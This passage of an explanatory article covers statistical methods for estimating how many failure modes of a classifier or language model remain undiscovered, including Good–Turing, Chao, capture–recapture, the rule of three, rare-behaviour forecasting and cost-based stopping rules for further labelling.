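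Recall fell for every method as the number of planted failures rose from one to three, and more of the reported groups matched no planted failure. Many misses occurred because a method had merged several failures into one group. Tests with a single planted failure therefore make methods look better than they are. Language models that search code for security flaws also find a smaller share of them when a file contains more. In one set of results in *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files that contained one, but only 39% in files that contained nine.

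How well a method works also depends on the kind of failure. Every method except Spotlight found fewer of the failures defined by seven features than of those defined by five. This may be partly because a failure with more conditions affects fewer images. All four methods did worse on failures that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Two settings of Spotlight had almost the same average recall but differed on broad and narrow failures, so the best setting may differ between failures in the same classifier.

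Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. A network trained on wrong labels must learn to recognise the planted group to mislabel it, so its internal features probably separate that group clearly. Training doesn't require a network that has never seen a white dog to represent white dogs separately. Planted groups also have error rates near 100% in SpotCheck, whereas a natural failure mode may affect only 40% of the images that fit its description. Finally, researchers can plant only failures that they can describe.

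But some planted failures are harder to find, since a combination of seven features is more obscure than "dogs with white fur". On photographs, natural failures can also take places among a method's ten groups that planted ones would otherwise fill. Plumb and colleagues do not settle how much planted and natural failures differ. A recall of 48% is therefore useful for comparing methods, but developers should not assume that a search of their own classifier has found 48% of its failures.

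### The chance that a failure escapes

If a failure mode causes errors on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs include none of these errors is (1 − p)^n. For a failure mode that affects 1 in 1,000 inputs and a sample of 3,000, this is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If there are ten unrelated failure modes, each this frequent, the chance that the sample misses at least one is about 40%.

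Here p is the rate of errors, not the rate of inputs that fit the description. If 1 in 1,000 photographs shows a white dog and the classifier gets 30% of those wrong, p is 0.0003, and a sample of 3,000 photographs has a 41% chance of including none of these errors. One error may also not be enough to reveal a pattern. If a failure affects 1 in 1,000 inputs and a developer needs to see three errors to notice it, they would have to label about 6,300 inputs, not 3,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing three.

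If a test of n random inputs finds no errors, the same formula lets the developer be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to eight sets of test prompts for language models. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, and it has a 12% chance of missing a failure that affects 1 in 1,000 prompts.

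These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, add less information. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster of related inputs and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 inputs are equivalent to about 880 independent ones.

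### How many future errors will come from unseen failure modes

Suppose a developer labels 4,000 random inputs and finds 200 errors. The errors fall into 45 failure modes, of which 18 appear once and 9 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future errors that will come from unseen modes is

f₁ / n = 18 / 200 = 9%

where f₁ is the number of modes seen once and n is the number of errors. The reasoning is that any of the 200 errors could have come last. In 18 cases out of 200, the last error would have belonged to a mode that the other 199 had not revealed. Since the classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, about 0.45% of future inputs will produce an error from an unseen mode.

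Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking Enigma codes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it into fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs to make it misbehave. The paper treats each path through the code, or each kind of crash, as a species, and each test as an animal caught in a survey. The estimate's root-mean-square error is below 1/√n, which is about 7 percentage points for 200 errors, so the 9% is rough.

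In *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the estimate to reports from people testing software before its release. The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples.

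They also point out that the estimate requires a record of every encounter. Developers usually merge duplicate bug reports, so each bug appears only once, and the formula would give 100% for such a list.

### How many failure modes remain

The Chao estimate uses the number of modes seen twice, f₂, to estimate how many modes remain unseen:

f₁² / (2 · f₂) = 18² / (2 × 9) = 18

The developer has found 45 failure modes, so there are probably at least 63. The formula follows from assuming that there are S equally common modes and that each is expected to appear λ times in the sample. About S · e^(−λ) modes will then appear zero times, S · λ · e^(−λ) once and S · (λ²/2) · e^(−λ) twice. Squaring the number of modes that appear once and dividing by twice the number that appear twice gives the number that are unseen. If some modes are rarer than others, more stay unseen than the formula predicts,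 so on average it gives a lower bound.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If three of the 18 modes seen once had appeared a second time, f₁ would be 15 and f₂ would be 12, and the estimate would fall from 18 to about 9. The total share of rare failures is easier to estimate than their number. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to the same question. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. The example assumes that another 21 rare meanings together made up 21% of possible answers. Good–Turing put the unseen share at 20%, while the Chao formula gave 2.25 unseen meanings instead of 21.

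A developer can also estimate how many new modes a larger sample would reveal. Böhme uses this formula, where f₀ is the estimated number of unseen modes and m is the number of additional errors:

new modes = f₀ · [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n · f₀ + f₁))^m]

In the example, examining another 100 errors would uncover about seven new modes, and the 100 after that only about four. As in the coupon collector's problem, the last few modes take the longest to find.

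### Comparing the results of two searches

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For failure modes, the two catches are the results of two independent searches. If one search finds 30 modes, another finds 24, and 12 are in both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

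The second search found 24 failure modes, including 12 of the 30 (40%) that the first search found. If it also found 40% of all the failure modes, there are 60 in total. The two searches together found 42, so about 18 remain. Chapman's correction for small samples gives a total of (31 × 25 / 13) − 1, or about 59.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a document or program. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found many evaluations of the statistical models but too little experience of using them in practice. Most of the evaluations recommended a model that allows some faults to be easier to find than others. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and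 that the estimates were substantially too low. A developer who has run only two searches for failure modes may therefore underestimate how many remain.

The main danger is that both searches miss the same failure modes, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a classifier has 100 failure modes, but only 60 show up in the embedding that both searches use. If one search finds 30 of those 60, the other independently finds 24, and 12 are in common, the estimate is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60, which omits the 40 modes that don't show up in the embedding. The estimate will be too high if the searches look in different places. For example, if one concentrates on confident errors and the other on uncertain ones, they will have few findings in common.

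*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions, where the true number of actions was known. When records went missing independently, 95% intervals contained the true number 95% of the time. In another simulation, the actions that one log could not show were also 20% more likely to go missing from the others. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time. They were hardly any wider, and a developer would have seen no sign of the problem in the estimate.

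Matching the findings is also difficult. In one of Theodoro's tests, the intervals contained the true number 95% of the time when records were linked by exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when they were linked by what the actions did. Failure modes have no identifiers, so someone has to decide whether "dogs in snow" and "animals on white backgrounds" are the same. In the example, the estimate is 48 if a lenient judge counts 15 matches and 90 if a strict judge counts 8.

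### Adaptive searches, arbitrary groups and changing inputs

The Good–Turing and Chao estimators assume that errors are sampled at random and that the probability of each failure mode stays the same. A guided search deliberately violates these assumptions. If it finds a misclassified white dog and then looks for more, white dogs fill the sample and modes seen only once make up a smaller share of it, even if the search has missed every other failure mode.

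Fuzzers adapt in a similar way. When Böhme predicted how much of a program's code a fuzzer would reach, most predictions were within one percentage point. But after ten minutes, when the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the code, the formula predicted 71.7% coverage at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had changed where it searched. Böhme found that this bias shrinks over a long run, but the estimates still apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

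Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a random sample separate from the guided search. Suppose that after the search they collect 200 errors from random inputs and find that 30 fit none of the failure modes on their list. Then about 15% of errors come from something the search missed. This estimate doesn't depend on how the search chose its queries.

The results also depend on how the developer groups the errors. Good–Turing gives 100% if every error is its own failure mode and 0% if all errors belong to one mode. Some of the 18 modes seen once may be isolated mistakes that will never recur, in which case 9% is too high. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much grouping matters in data from wearable motion sensors. It estimates a related quantity, the share of inputs in use that belong to groups with fewer than five examples in the data. Grouping by activity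 alone gave 14 groups. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78 groups and a higher estimate, and still finer groups raised it to about 95%.

Pal and colleagues again got about 95% for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code, and they take the agreement as evidence that the method is general. But dividing so few admissions among many codes will leave most groups with fewer than five examples in any dataset. A classifier may also handle a rare group well, so having few examples of a group does not mean that the classifier fails on it.

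In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose grouping the same fuzzing results into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 or 60 minutes, to see whether the estimates agree. Developers could adapt this check for a classifier by having two people sort the same errors separately and comparing the resulting estimates. If the estimates differ greatly, neither is reliable.

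None of these methods accounts for inputs that change after deployment. Kaur found that the prompts in two widely used safety tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary user queries. Finding no failures on such prompts puts no upper bound on failures in ordinary use unless the developer has reason to think the test prompts resemble ordinary queries.

### Forecasting a rare behaviour from a small test

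*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst case will be when a language model answers far more queries than its developers have tested. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so each query has a probability p of producing an unwanted answer. The researchers measure p for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer queries.

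For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have a p of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On the fitted line, it falls by another third each time queries become ten times rarer, so the highest p among 100,000 queries should be about 0.13.

The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source.

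The method could help with a known failure in a classifier, such as errors on white dogs. A classifier usually gives the same answer every time it is run on the same input, so the developer would replace p with the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. But someone has to name the behaviour first, so the method cannot estimate how many unknown failure modes remain.

### Deciding whether to pay for more labels

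The estimates so far count errors or failure modes but don't account for their severity. An error that occurs on 1 in 100 inputs and costs $1 each time costs an average of one cent per input, while one that occurs on 1 in 100,000 inputs and costs $10,000 averages ten cents. Pal and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the probability of each rare group by a weight for the harm that a failure in it would cause.

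Some software testers already weigh risk against the effort of further testing. *Raise or Check?* (2026) describes a system that decides each day whether a project needs extra fuzzing, based on the estimated likelihood that the day's changes introduced a security flaw. In simulations based on 15 projects, the most efficient strategy used about 92 fuzzing sessions for each flaw it found.

By the same reasoning, the search for a classifier's failure modes should stop when finding the next one would cost more than the harm that fixing it would prevent. In the earlier example, 0.45% of inputs will produce errors from unseen modes, so finding the next mode by random search takes about 222 labels (1 / 0.0045). At 50 cents per label, that costs $111.

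If the classifier processes a million inputs before its next version, about 4,500 of them will produce errors from unseen modes. If these errors are spread evenly over the estimated 18 modes, each mode will cause 250 errors and, at $2 per error, $500 of harm. If half of all repairs succeed, finding a mode is worth $250 before the cost of the repair. This is more than $111, so the developer should continue searching.

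The developer then labels another 4,000 inputs and has 400 errors in all, with 12 modes seen once and 12 seen twice. Unseen modes now account for an estimated 3% of errors, or 0.15% of inputs, and the Chao estimate is six unseen modes. Each would cause about 250 errors, so finding one is still worth $250. But the next discovery will take about 667 labels and cost $333, so the developer should stop the random search. A guided search may still be worthwhile if it finds new modes with fewer labels.

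The least certain number in this calculation is the harm from failures that nobody has seen. If one in ten of the remaining modes would cost $100 per error instead of $2, the average cost per error rises to $11.80, the value of finding a mode rises to $1,475, and the developer should keep searching. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with the worst harm that seems plausible, as well as the average harm from failures already found.

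When a single failure could do great harm, Kaur's rule sets how much evidence is needed before release. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer thinks failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. The tests must shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 random inputs without a failure. If the two rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it takes 92,097 inputs, which would cost about $46,000 to label at 50 cents each.
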